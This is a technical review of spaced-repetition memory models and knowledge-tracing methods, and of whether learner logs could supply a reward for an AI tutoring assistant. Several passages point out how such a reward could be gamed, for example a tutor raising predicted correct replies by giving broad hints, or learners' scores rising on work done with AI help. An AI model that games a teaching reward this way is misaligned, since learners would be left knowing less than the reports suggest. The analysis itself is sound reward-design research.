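On Ebbinghaus's exponential curve, people forget the same fraction of what they still remember in each equal period of time. With a half-life of 10 days, recall is 50% after 10 days, 25% after 20 and 0.1% after 100. A power law starts similarly but then falls more slowly. For example, the curve $1/(1 + t/10)$ also gives 50% after 10 days, but 33% after 20 and 9% after 100. A test at 10 days couldn't distinguish these curves, but their predictions at 100 days differ by a factor of about 90, so estimates for long horizons depend heavily on the assumed curve.

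Schill (2026), in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition*, derives a power law in a model called SBD, which has only seven weights. The letters stand for stability, brittleness and difficulty, the three numbers that SBD stores for each card. Suppose that every memory fades exponentially but at its own rate $r$, so that it survives to age $a$ with probability $e^{-ra}$. Nobody knows the rate for a particular card, so SBD assigns it a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers. Averaging over all the possible rates gives the chance of recall:

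$$R = \left(1 + \frac{a}{s}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the stability, and $\alpha$ grows with the card's difficulty. The curve flattens because fragile memories disappear first, leaving the sturdier ones.

The same assumption determines how a successful review changes a memory's stability. The Gamma distribution gives a rate $r$ a weight proportional to $r^{\alpha-1}e^{-sr}$. If the learner recalls the card at age $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by $e^{-ra}$, the chance that a memory with that rate survives to age $a$. The new weight is proportional to $r^{\alpha-1}e^{-(s+a)r}$, the same distribution with $s + a$ in place of $s$, so a successful review adds the memory's age $a$ to its stability $s$.

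For example, a card might have a stability of 10 and an $\alpha$ of 1, with age measured in days since the last review. If the learner recalls it after one day, when the predicted chance of recall was 91%, its stability rises to 11. If the learner recalls it after 10 days, when the chance was 50%, its stability doubles to 20. The formula therefore reproduces the benefit of spacing, because recalling a card when the predicted chance was low is better evidence of a durable memory.

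After a failure, SBD multiplies stability by $(1-R)^{w}$, where $w$ is a fitted weight. With $w = 1$, forgetting the card after 10 days would halve its stability to 5, while forgetting it after one day would cut it to 0.9.

The full model adjusts a memory's age in two ways. It compresses time, so old memories fade more slowly, and it adds a little age to a memory that has just been reviewed. Brittleness controls the added age, which is largest after a failure. Because of this added age, SBD never predicts certain recall straight after a review, unlike half-life regression.

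### Accuracy on Anki's logs

Researchers test these models on *Anki Revlogs 10K*, a public dataset of about 727 million reviews from 10,000 Anki users. The dataset includes only users with at least 5,000 log entries, so it represents committed users. Users grade their own recall by pressing "again", "hard", "good" or "easy" after seeing the answer, and the models count every rating except "again" as recall.

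Schill fitted SBD and FSRS-7 to half of the users and tested them on a quarter. The main measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A predicted recall probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the learner remembers and 2.30 if the learner forgets, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The calibration error in the table compares the average prediction with the share of cards that users recalled, within groups of reviews that have similar intervals and histories.

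| Model | Weights | Adjusted to each user | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSRS-7 | 34 | yes | 0.3237 | 0.0577 | 0.7517 |
| SBD | 7 | yes | 0.3279 | 0.0593 | 0.7441 |
| FSRS-7 | 34 | no | 0.3454 | 0.0900 | 0.7282 |
| SBD | 7 | no | 0.3469 | 0.0878 | 0.7224 |

FSRS-7 is only about 1% better in log loss and AUC, despite having 27 more weights. Adjusting either model to the individual user matters more than which model is used. Schill prefers the simpler model because the logs cover only the intervals that earlier schedulers set, and a model with a reason for every part is more likely to stay accurate at other intervals. That is plausible, but these scores can't confirm it because the test data come from the same schedulers. This matters for an assistant because few logs show what happens when someone sees a word once and then not again for three months.

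Neural networks are more accurate than both. The *SRS Benchmark*, a public leaderboard run by the Open Spaced Repetition project, compares dozens of models on the same Anki data. The figures below are for May 2026 and exclude same-day reviews. The benchmark used an earlier draft of FSRS-7 and had to omit the difficulty part of DASH.

| Model | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-P (neural network) | 0.277 | 0.833 |
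| RWKV (neural network) | 0.319 | 0.768 |
| Moving average of the user's recent results | 0.337 | 0.700 |
| FSRS-7 | 0.344 | 0.707 |
| DASH | 0.368 | 0.631 |
| The user's average recall rate | 0.395 | 0.500 |
| Half-life regression | 0.469 | 0.637 |

The leading model, RWKV-P, has about 2.8 million weights. The *SRS Benchmark* explains that its inputs cover the user's whole history with all cards, including how long each answer took, how the cards are organised and the day of the week. But RWKV-P makes its prediction just before the review, using everything up to that moment. An assistant's reward would need a forecast made on the day of the explanation, about a test two weeks later. RWKV, which unlike RWKV-P predicts a forgetting curve, is a better guide to how accurate that forecast could be.

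Half-life regression ranks cards by how likely people are to forget them more accurately than the user's average recall rate does. But its predicted probabilities are so inaccurate that using the user's average for every card gives a better log loss.

The moving average predicts recall only from whether the user's latest reviews went well. It ignores the card and the interval, yet its log loss is slightly lower than that of FSRS-7. This suggests that much of what these models can predict is how well a person is doing at the moment, which is useful for scheduling reviews but not for deciding which of two explanations of *avocat* to reward.

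### The missing explanation

Most of these models don't use a card's content or how it was taught. Randazzo and Campbell note that half-life regression, DASH and FSRS predict recall of a card only from earlier reviews of that card, and treat the card as an arbitrary ID. If a learner knows every other US president, that doesn't change the prediction for a new card about Lincoln.

Shu, Balepur and colleagues (2024) built KAR3L, a memory model that does use the flashcards' text. They collected 123,143 reviews of trivia flashcards from 543 people. To predict whether someone will recall a card, KAR3L finds the five most similar cards in that person's history and combines their text and results with those of the card itself. The language model BERT turns the text into numbers. In one example, a right answer about James Garfield raised the predicted recall of a card about Abraham Lincoln.

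On cards that people had studied before, KAR3L reached an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.752 for the version of FSRS available then. On new cards, for which FSRS can't make a specific prediction, KAR3L reached 0.786. In a separate test, removing the text lowered the AUC on new cards from 0.740 to 0.612. KAR3L was worse than FSRS at predicting failures. When people forgot a card they had studied before, KAR3L had given them a less than 50% chance of recall only 25% of the time, compared with 52% for FSRS.

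KAR3L can't use a flashcard's text to distinguish between different ways of teaching the same word. The card for *avocat* has the same two sides whether the learner was first given a bare translation or worked out its meaning from "advocate".

Researchers can't easily fill this gap with existing logs. Anki's dataset has card and deck identifiers, ratings and times, but no text. Randazzo's *Proposal* for an open dataset explains that the privacy policy of Anki's online service lets researchers use review histories but not card contents. The proposal asks users to volunteer both. Even with both, the log wouldn't show whether someone learned a word from a teacher, a book or a chatbot.

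When a student writes *es* where French needs *est*, Duolingo can explain the mistake. But the data that Settles and Meeder released contain only the word, the times and the numbers of right answers, so they don't show whether the student saw an explanation.

A well-calibrated model can be useless for comparing explanations. Suppose, as before, that 60% of learners remember *avocat* after answer B and 50% after answer A, and that equal numbers of learners get each answer. A model with no information about the explanation would predict 55% for everyone. That prediction matches the average for the whole group, but it gives A and B the same reward. The estimates would start to differ after the first review, because more of B's learners would pass, but that information comes from the test rather than the model.

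Half-life regression accepts any feature, so a developer could easily add one for the type of explanation, such as whether the assistant asked the learner to guess first. If the fitted weight were 0.3, guessing first would be associated with a half-life about 23% longer. The developer would need logs that link each review to the explanation before it, and would have to rule out that keen students were simply more likely to get that kind of explanation.

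## How is mastery of a skill estimated from answers?

Memory models deal with particular items, such as the meaning of *avocat*. But people also ask assistants to teach them skills, such as adding fractions, which they must apply to questions they haven't seen before. Tutoring programs use knowledge tracing to estimate how well a student has mastered such a skill and to decide when the student has practised enough.

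Using knowledge tracing as a source of reward would save a lot of waiting, because it gives a new estimate of mastery after every answer. However, researchers mostly judge these models by how well they predict the next answer, which usually comes within minutes of the last one. A model can predict the next answer well and still be wrong about what the learner has mastered.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

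In the 1990s, Corbett and Anderson developed Bayesian knowledge tracing for a tutor that taught students to write short programs. The tutor set exercises on each programming rule until the student had probably mastered it. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an introduction to the subject, the method is still the most widely used form of knowledge tracing at scale.

The model assumes that a learner either has mastered a skill or hasn't, with nothing in between. Nobody can observe which is true, so the model keeps a probability of mastery for each skill. Four parameters connect that probability to the learner's answers:

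| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, $k$ | Chance that the learner had mastered the skill before the first question | 0.3 |
| Learn, $t$ | Chance that a learner without mastery gains it at each question | 0.1 |
| Slip, $s$ | Chance of a wrong answer despite mastery | 0.1 |
| Guess, $g$ | Chance of a right answer without mastery | 0.2 |

A guess parameter of 0.2 would suit a multiple-choice question with five options.

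Each answer changes the probability of mastery, $m$, in two steps. First, Bayes' rule takes account of the answer:

$$m_{\text{right}} = \frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)g}, \qquad m_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{m s}{m s + (1-m)(1-g)}$$

Then the model allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill while working on the question. If $m'$ is the result of the first step, the new estimate is

$$m_{\text{next}} = m' + (1-m')\,t$$

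Suppose a learner starts at 0.3 and correctly adds ½ and ⅓. The first step gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the second raises it to 0.69. If the learner gets the next question wrong, the first step lowers the estimate to 0.22 and the second returns it to 0.30. The order of the answers matters because the learner could master the skill between questions, so a wrong answer followed by a right one would have left the estimate at 0.49. Three right answers in a row would have raised it to 0.98, above the 0.95 that tutoring programs often treat as mastery.

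Only the first attempt at each question counts, and a request for help usually counts as a wrong answer. Treating help requests this way is reasonable in a practice program, where students are supposed to try each question alone. It would be harder to do in a chat assistant, which people mostly use to ask for help.

The standard model also leaves out forgetting, as *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* points out. The estimate in the example fell from 0.69 to 0.30 because the wrong answer was evidence that the learner had never mastered the skill. Time alone doesn't change the estimate, so a learner who reaches 0.98 and then stops practising stays at 0.98, and the model predicts an 89% chance of a right answer whether the next question comes tomorrow or in a year.

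Real learners get worse at a skill when they go without practising it, and a reward for retention depends on this drop. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, analysed the answers of 25,000 students on Junyi Academy, an online learning platform. Adjusted for differences between topics, the students' accuracy was 75% when they had last practised the topic less than an hour earlier and 59% when the gap was longer than 30 days.

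### Same answers, different mastery

Developers have to fit the four parameters to data, and answers alone may not determine them. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) gives three sets of parameters that predict practically the same performance. The last three rows of the table follow from the parameters.

| | No guessing | Some guessing | Much guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
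| Learn | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Students right on question 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Students right on question 10 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Students with mastery at question 10 | 83% | 75% | 62% |

To see why the performance matches, take the share of students who answer question $n$ correctly:

$$(1-s) - (1-s-g)(1-k)(1-t)^{n-1}$$

The prior and the guess parameter appear only in the product $(1-s-g)(1-k)$, which is about 0.42 in all three columns. A higher guess parameter can therefore make up for a lower prior. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that, in general, this curve depends on only three quantities, so the curve can't determine all four parameters.

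The choice between the columns affects how much practice a tutor gives. Beck and Chang calculated that students would need 24 practice questions to reach a 95% chance of mastery under the first set of parameters and 32 under the third. They called this an identifiability problem, meaning that the developer can't determine from the data which parameters are correct.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) disagreed in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, using a known result about this class of models to show that the data do determine the parameters under mild conditions. The three sets agree only on the average at each question, but a log also records each student's answers. With no guessing, a student who gets the first question right must have mastered the skill, and so has a 95% chance of getting the second right. With much guessing, the chance is only 58%.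 These cases would be easy to tell apart with enough pairs of answers.

According to Doroudi and Brunskill, the best-fitting parameters may not mean what their names suggest, a problem they call semantic model degeneracy. It can arise because real learning doesn't follow the model's assumptions, for instance if students improve gradually instead of jumping from no mastery to mastery. Fitting then adjusts the four parameters to match a process they weren't designed to describe.

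Beck and Chang fitted the model to data from 360 children reading aloud to a computer tutor, and treated each of 3,532 English words as a skill. For "bought", "Rome" and "twist", the fitted parameters implied that children would need 302, 5,306 and 22,313 practice opportunities to learn them. Beck and Chang then added priors, which are starting assumptions that pull each parameter towards plausible values unless the data provide strong evidence against them, and the estimates fell to 24, 16 and 15. Yet predictive accuracy on new students, measured by AUC, rose only from 0.614 to 0.620, so it hardly distinguished a model in which children learn "twist" in 15 attempts from one in which they practically never learn it.

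*StanBKT* (2026) is newer software that makes such priors easier to use and reports how uncertain each parameter is, instead of a single best value. This would help a developer notice when the data barely constrain the learn parameter, but in that case the priors would largely determine the reward.

Adding a forgetting parameter has the same problem. Kostanian and Beklaryan built a different model, based on differential equations, in which each topic has its own forgetting rate, but the fitted rates mostly measured how often students got a topic wrong. On the Junyi data, the rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the topics' difficulty. Students may well forget hard topics faster, but the correlation was still 0.83 after the researchers shuffled the order of each student's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting. It was 0.72 in simulated data where all topics had the same forgetting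 rate.

The logs were a large part of the problem. About 97% of the gaps between answers were shorter than an hour, so the few answers that came after a day or more barely affected the fit. Kostanian and Beklaryan also simulated a course with planned breaks and tests around them. If forgetting affected the simulated answers strongly enough, the fitted rates partly tracked the true ones, and shuffling removed the relationship. A developer would probably gain more from a modest number of planned, delayed questions than from millions more answers given minutes apart.

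### Deep knowledge tracing

Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, replaced the four parameters with a recurrent neural network. Such a network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. At each step $t$, it combines the old memory $h_{t-1}$ with the latest input $x_t$, and turns the new memory into predictions:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p_t = \sigma(W h_t + b)$$

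Each input combines the skill with whether the answer was right, so 149 skills give 298 possible inputs. A wrong answer on skill 12 might be input 12 and a right answer input 161 (12 + 149). The output $p_t$ lists, for each of the 149 skills, the probability that the student would answer a question on that skill correctly. If the next question is on skill 40, training compares only the 40th probability with the student's answer and adjusts the network to improve that prediction.

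Deep knowledge tracing keeps one memory for all the skills together, so a right answer on multiplying fractions can raise the prediction for dividing them. Standard Bayesian tracing can't do this because it treats each skill separately. But deep knowledge tracing has no mastery parameter, and people use "mastery estimate" to mean its predicted chance of a right answer.

Piech and colleagues reported an AUC 25% higher than the best earlier result on a standard benchmark. The new model scored over 0.80 on data from ASSISTments, an American platform for school maths, while Bayesian tracing scored 0.67, according to *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021).

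Two teams re-examined the result in 2016. Xiong and colleagues found that the ASSISTments data contained duplicated rows. A question that involved two skills also appeared as two rows with the same answer, so a network could predict the second row by copying the first. They found that, on properly prepared data, deep knowledge tracing had no overall advantage over performance factors analysis, a simple method based on counts of a student's right and wrong answers.

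Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer suggested that the network was using information that Bayesian tracing couldn't: recent performance, the order in which skills came up, similarities between skills and differences in students' general ability. When they extended Bayesian tracing to use this kind of information, it performed about as well as the network. The network's gain was real, but it didn't require a deep network or a new insight into how people learn.

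Later comparisons mostly support them. On the 2017 ASSISTments data, Kostanian and Beklaryan measured an AUC of 0.697 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.627 for standard Bayesian tracing. But according to *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, Bayesian tracing performs better when it assumes each student has an overall ability that influences every skill. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (2023) found that logistic regression on simple counts was among the top models on two large datasets. Newer networks haven't added much either. *pyKT* (2022) compared nine deep models on the 2015 ASSISTments data, and the best had an AUC of 0.729, compared with 0.727 for the original deep knowledge tracing model.

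Accuracy also doesn't guarantee sensible updates. Yeung and Yeung reported in 2018 that the network's prediction for a skill could fall after a student correctly answered a question on it. They added a penalty for this and other inconsistencies. The resulting model, DKT+, is the one that scored 0.729, so a serious flaw in the updates barely affected the AUC.

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared the network's predictions at successive attempts on the same skill. In 41% of cases, the prediction fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one. Some of these changes may be justified, because students can learn from a mistake, and answers on other skills can also affect the prediction. But if the reward were the change in the prediction, an assistant could lose reward when its explanation led to a right answer.

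*UNVaMP* (Cook, Zerouali and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of volatility as a known weakness of deep tracing models and penalises abrupt changes in the estimated state. One version of the model also gives a readable proficiency estimate for each skill, and it was only slightly less accurate than the version without readable estimates. Smoother estimates would make the reward less erratic, though they could still be wrong.

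### Tracing from conversation

A conversation with an assistant doesn't include a list of answers marked right or wrong. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 explicitly modelled what the learner knew. Nine of those also used that estimate within a defined teaching policy and measured some outcome.

*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) treats a maths conversation as a series of small tests. Whenever the tutor asks a question that checks the student's understanding, the reply counts as right or wrong. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, to predict the next reply from the maths problem, the conversation so far and the tutor's latest question.

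The language model first has to describe the student's ability with one word, "GOOD" or "BAD". The team takes the difference between the scores that the model gives to the two words as the ability $\theta$. The difference between its scores for "HARD" and "EASY" gives the difficulty $d$ of the tutor's question. The predicted chance of a right reply is then

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - d)\big)$$

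where $\alpha$ is a fitted number. If $\alpha$ is 1, an ability of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0.7 give a 62% chance.

The team tested this on 393 real conversations from Eedi, a maths platform, and on 588 from MathDial, in which people tutored students simulated by GPT-3.5. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Model | Real students | Simulated students |
|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.547 | 0.631 |
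| LLMKT, an earlier model that uses the text | 0.649 | 0.760 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.653 | 0.766 |

Using the text improved the predictions far more than estimating difficulty did, but even the best model was only moderately good at predicting real students' answers. All the models did better on simulated students. This may be because simulated students behave more predictably, but the tutors and problems were also different. The results are also less certain because a language model decided which replies were right.

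Unlike most of the memory models, a model of this kind could give different predictions for two explanations of the same thing. Scarlatos and colleagues have already based part of a tutor's reward on whether the student is predicted to reply correctly. But the prediction covers only the next reply, which a tutor can make more likely to be right by giving a broad hint.

### Language models as learner models

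A developer could also skip the tracing model and ask a language model whether the student will get the next question right. Hooshyar and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on ASSISTments data. Each prompt listed the student's earlier questions by number, with the skill and result for each. The researchers tested the model as released and after fine-tuning it on the answers of several thousand students.

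| Model | AUC | Changes in the wrong direction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 40.6% | 51 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 45.3% | 198 hours |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 0.69 | 50.1% | none |

Without fine-tuning, the language model's estimates were as likely to move in the wrong direction as the right one. Fine-tuning helped, but it made the estimates fluctuate much more. The estimate for one student dropped to 50% after two right answers in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, then rose to 85% after a third.

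This was a hard test for a language model because question numbers give it nothing to reason about. Hooshyar and colleagues cite other work in which GPT-4 matched deep tracing models at predicting single answers when the prompts described the questions in words.

In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) released ASSISTments data with the full text of the questions and the students' answers. They gave four larger open models the histories of 500 students and had each make about 27,000 predictions of whether a student would answer correctly. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 56.2% of the time, while always predicting a right answer would have scored 51.3%. Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted 85.4% of the students' right answers but only 12.6% of their wrong ones, so a tutor that relied on it would miss most of the students who needed help. Showing the models 400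 earlier answers instead of 50 made almost no difference.

These scores partly reflect how the team chose the questions. From each block of ten, it took the first question the student got right and the first they got wrong, where there was one of each. Strong and weak students therefore had similar success rates in the test, so knowing how good a student was helped little. This makes the test harder than ordinary knowledge tracing, but also more relevant to a reward, which shouldn't depend mainly on whether the assistant got a strong student.

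The same models were better at judging questions than at judging students. GPT-OSS-120B picked the harder of two problems 68.6% of the time. All the models in both studies came out in 2024 or 2025, and Worden and colleagues didn't fine-tune theirs, so newer or fine-tuned models may do much better.

### From predicting answers to rewarding teaching

The simplest reward based on knowledge tracing would give the assistant credit for each rise in estimated mastery. In the fractions example, one right answer raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.69. Of this 0.39 increase, 0.36 came from Bayes' rule, which treats the answer as evidence of what the learner could already do. Only 0.03 came from the assumed chance of learning. The assistant would therefore get most of its reward for finding out that the learner had mastered the skill, even if it had taught them nothing.

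Averaging over many learners removes this problem but leaves another. If learners' answers match the model's predictions, some estimates rise and others fall, but the average rises by 0.07 per question, an amount set entirely by the parameters (0.7 × 0.1). As with the memory models, a good explanation would receive no more reward than a useless one until learners' answers began to differ.

A developer could instead fit a separate learn parameter for each type of explanation and reward the types with the highest values. This would at least reward an estimate of learning, but the estimate can be unreliable. In Beck and Chang's fits, the learn parameter was 0.002 or lower for about a quarter of the words. Čechák and Pelánek's *Better Model, Worse Predictions* describes a similar problem with another common student model. It uses simulated data to show that researchers can be misled if they choose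 the version with the best predictions and then treat its parameters as evidence of learning.

Checking the estimates against a test outside the practice program would be safer. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) did this, using estimates of knowledge derived from deep knowledge tracing. They correlated better with students' scores on a later test than estimates from standard Bayesian tracing did. Deep models may therefore contain useful information about learning, despite their erratic updates. However, estimates can correlate well with test scores just by identifying the stronger students, which wouldn't help a developer choose between two explanations.

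## Can a log show that the teaching caused the remembering?

A log can show that a learner remembered *avocat* two weeks after a particular explanation, but not whether the learner would have remembered it anyway. An assistant should earn reward only for the difference its explanation made. Measuring that difference requires comparing what the learner remembered with what the same learner would have remembered after a different explanation.

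### The effect of an explanation

Let $Y_i(B)$ be 1 if learner $i$ would recall the word two weeks after answer B and 0 if not, and define $Y_i(A)$ in the same way for answer A. The effect of choosing B for this learner is

$$Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)$$

The effect of choosing B over A is 1 if the learner would remember only after B, −1 if they would remember only after A, and 0 if the choice makes no difference. Statisticians call the result after A and the result after B potential outcomes. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* that nobody observes both for the same student.

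A developer can still try to estimate the average effect over many learners. The obvious estimate is the recall rate after B minus the recall rate after A, but that difference has two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y(B)-Y(A)\mid \text{got } B]}_{\text{effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{E[Y(A)\mid \text{got } B]-E[Y(A)\mid \text{got } A]}_{\text{head start}}$$

Here $E$ means the average. The head start is how much better B's learners would have done than A's if everyone had got A.

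For example, an assistant might teach the word *avocat* to 100 keen learners and 100 casual ones, and give answer B mostly to the keen ones because they tend to ask for more detail.

| Learners | Got A | Remembered | Got B | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Casual | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 38 (38%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

Answer B raises recall by 10 points in both groups, but the totals differ by 34 points. The other 24 points come from the head start. A developer who knew which learners were keen could compare the answers among equally keen learners, but review logs don't record keenness.

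### A scheduler that hides the difference

A log can also mislead when the learners are identical, because the scheduler controls when they are tested. According to *DAS3H* (2019), schedulers commonly pick the item whose estimated memory strength is closest to a fixed value, such as a 90% chance of recall.

Suppose explanation A is the better one for a different word. It gives a half-life of 20 days, while explanation B gives 10. On Ebbinghaus's curve, recall falls to 90% after $h \log_2(1/0.9)$ days, or about 0.152 times the half-life $h$.

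| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 20 days | 10 days |
| Scheduler tests after | 3.0 days | 1.5 days |
| Recall in the log | 90% | 90% |
| Recall on a fixed test at 7 days | 78% | 62% |

If the reward were based on the recall rate in the log, A and B would get the same reward, even though A's learners would score 16 points higher on a test after a week.

The scheduler doesn't have the half-lives at first. If it tested both words after two days, recall would be 93% for A and 87% for B. It would then space out A's reviews, and the recall rates would converge. The difference would then appear in the log as longer intervals for A. To estimate recall at seven days from those intervals, a developer has to assume a forgetting curve.

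*Evaluation of an Adaptive Practice System for Learning Geography Facts*, by Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek, describes a real system that asks people to find countries and cities on a map. It aims for a fixed error rate of 20%, partly by changing the number of answer options. In the fully adaptive version, learners' error rates clustered around 20%. Error rates fell with practice when the system chose places at random but stayed more constant when it chose them adaptively, which made them a poorer measure of what people were learning.

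### Who gets which explanation

Prior knowledge is probably the largest source of a head start. In a 2023 study of 27 educational datasets, Koedinger and colleagues estimated how much practice students needed to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and a student at the 75th needed about 4. For students at the same percentiles of learning speed, the estimates were 8 and 7. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found that the small spread in learning speed depended on which attempts the analysis included, but the large spread in initial knowledge barely changed. So if one explanation happens to go to people who know a little more French, it could easily look better than one that teaches more.

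Help creates the opposite problem because learners tend to get it where they know least. In *Does Help Help?*, Chang, Beck and colleagues (2006) studied the tutor that listens to children read aloud. They extended Bayesian knowledge tracing with separate parameters for words the child had just received help on.

| Parameter | No help | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (word already known) | 0.660 | 0.278 |
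| Learn | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| Guess (right without knowing the word) | 0.655 | 0.944 |
| Slip (wrong despite knowing it) | 0.058 | 0.009 |

Children were much less likely to already know the words they got help with, so a raw comparison would make help look harmful. The guess parameter measures the immediate benefit. After help, a child who didn't know a word would still read it correctly 94% of the time, perhaps by repeating what the tutor had just said. The learn parameter, which measures the lasting benefit, rose by only half a percentage point.

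Even the direction of the effect depends on the analysis. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) evaluated the same tutor's help in three ways. Help appeared harmful in two of the analyses and beneficial in the third, which also estimated what the children knew. The researchers trust the third most, which is reasonable because it accounts for prior knowledge. But in the 2006 study, the model with help predicted new students' reading slightly worse than the one without (an AUC of 0.612 against 0.615), so predictive accuracy doesn't settle the question, though an experiment could.

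The order of items can mislead too. In *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek consider a course in which the questions get harder exactly as fast as the students improve. The success rate stays flat, as it would if the difficulty stayed the same and nobody learned anything. It would therefore not show any improvement from an explanation that usually comes late in the course.

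### What happens before the test

Learners can study elsewhere between the explanation and the test. About 20% of the answers in the geography system came from groups who seemed to be using it in school, and other learners were preparing for exams at home. The log doesn't show what they learned from teachers or atlases. *Optimizing Human Learning* (Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2017) notes a similar gap in Duolingo's log, where a learner's first recorded session on a word may not be the first time they practised it.

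Outside study makes effects harder to detect even when it is equally common after both explanations. If 20% of each group learns *avocat* in a French lesson before the test, recall rises from 50% to 60% after A and from 60% to 68% after B, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If B's learners attend more lessons than A's, the gap grows for a reason unrelated to B.

Learners can also look up an answer or get it from an AI system, and the log will record a success. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* describes an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions in which people who delegated the work to AI were fast and made few errors, but showed the least independent understanding. In an experiment described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had worked with AI help solved 78% of the later test problems, compared with 85% for a control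 group. Both figures cover only people who had answered every pretest question correctly. An assistant that scored its learners on work they did with its help could therefore record high scores while they learned less.

The coding sessions in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also included people who used AI to learn. A log that records only right and wrong answers isn't enough to tell them apart from people who delegated the work to AI.

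### The answers that are missing

Some learners quit before the test, and this can raise the average score even if nobody learns anything. In an example from Pelánek and colleagues, half the students always get 50% of questions right and the other half always get 80%, so the average starts at 65%. If half of the weaker students leave, the average rises to 70%, which looks like progress in the log. An explanation that drives weaker learners away could look effective for the same reason.

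The share of people who quit a study doesn't show how much bias their leaving causes. *Personalized Multimodal Feedback Using Multiple External Representations* (2026) compared physics students who took the final test with those who didn't. In one cohort, 83% took it, and they had scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the pretest than those who didn't. In another, only 34% took it, but the two groups had about the same pretest scores. The groups may still have differed in motivation, which a pretest doesn't measure. Learners who stay may also skip questions that seem too easy or too hard, which *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) lists among the limits of a study app's logs.

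Successful learners also drop out of the logs, because many tutoring programs stop asking about a skill once the student seems to have mastered it. The later answers therefore come mostly from students who are struggling. Pelánek and colleagues simulated students who learned exactly as Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes, then fitted the model to their answers.

| Parameter | True value | Fitted, 20 answers per student | Fitted, stopping after three right in a row |
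|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Learn | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slip | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The fitted values were close to the true ones when every student gave 20 answers. Under the stopping rule, the estimated learn parameter was almost three times too high, even though the model's assumptions about how these students learned were exactly correct. A developer who used this estimate as a reward would be rewarding the assistant for an error caused by the stopping rule.

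Lee and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in real data. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated spread in learning speed rose by a median of 118%.

Flashcard systems can lose track of successes in the same way. In the model of the Leitner system in *Unbounded Human Learning* (Reddy, Labutov and colleagues, 2016), a card leaves the system when the learner recalls it from the last box. The best-taught words would tend to leave first, and the log would never show whether people still knew them months later.

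### When the policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted under one economic policy may fail under another, because people change their behavior in response. Schill applies this argument, known as the Lucas critique, to memory models, which may fail when a new scheduler chooses intervals that are missing from the old log.

Suppose explanations A and B, with half-lives of 20 and 10 days, are always reviewed at 90% recall, which is after 3.0 days for A and 1.5 for B. An exponential curve fits those reviews perfectly, but so does the power law $1/(1+t/s)$ with a suitable $s$ for each explanation, so no number of reviews at 90% recall could show which curve is right. After 60 days, the exponential curve predicts recall of 12.5% for A and 1.6% for B, which would make A's learners eight times as likely to remember. The power law predicts 31% and 19%, which would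 make them less than twice as likely.

An assistant's policy includes how it teaches as well as when. If it starts asking people to guess before it explains, some may think harder and others may go elsewhere for a quick translation. A memory model fitted to the log from before the change wouldn't reflect either reaction. A simulation wouldn't show the effect of the change either, because simulators also rely on memory models and, as Schill notes, can't capture how users behave in a new environment. Live comparisons could show it, but Schill reports that spaced repetition research has no live comparisons between state-of-the-art algorithms.

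A system's mistakes can also keep it from collecting the data that would reveal them. Pelánek and colleagues imagine a tutoring system built on the false assumption that students must master concept A before concept B. It offers B only to students who have mastered A, so it never collects data on students who could do B without A.

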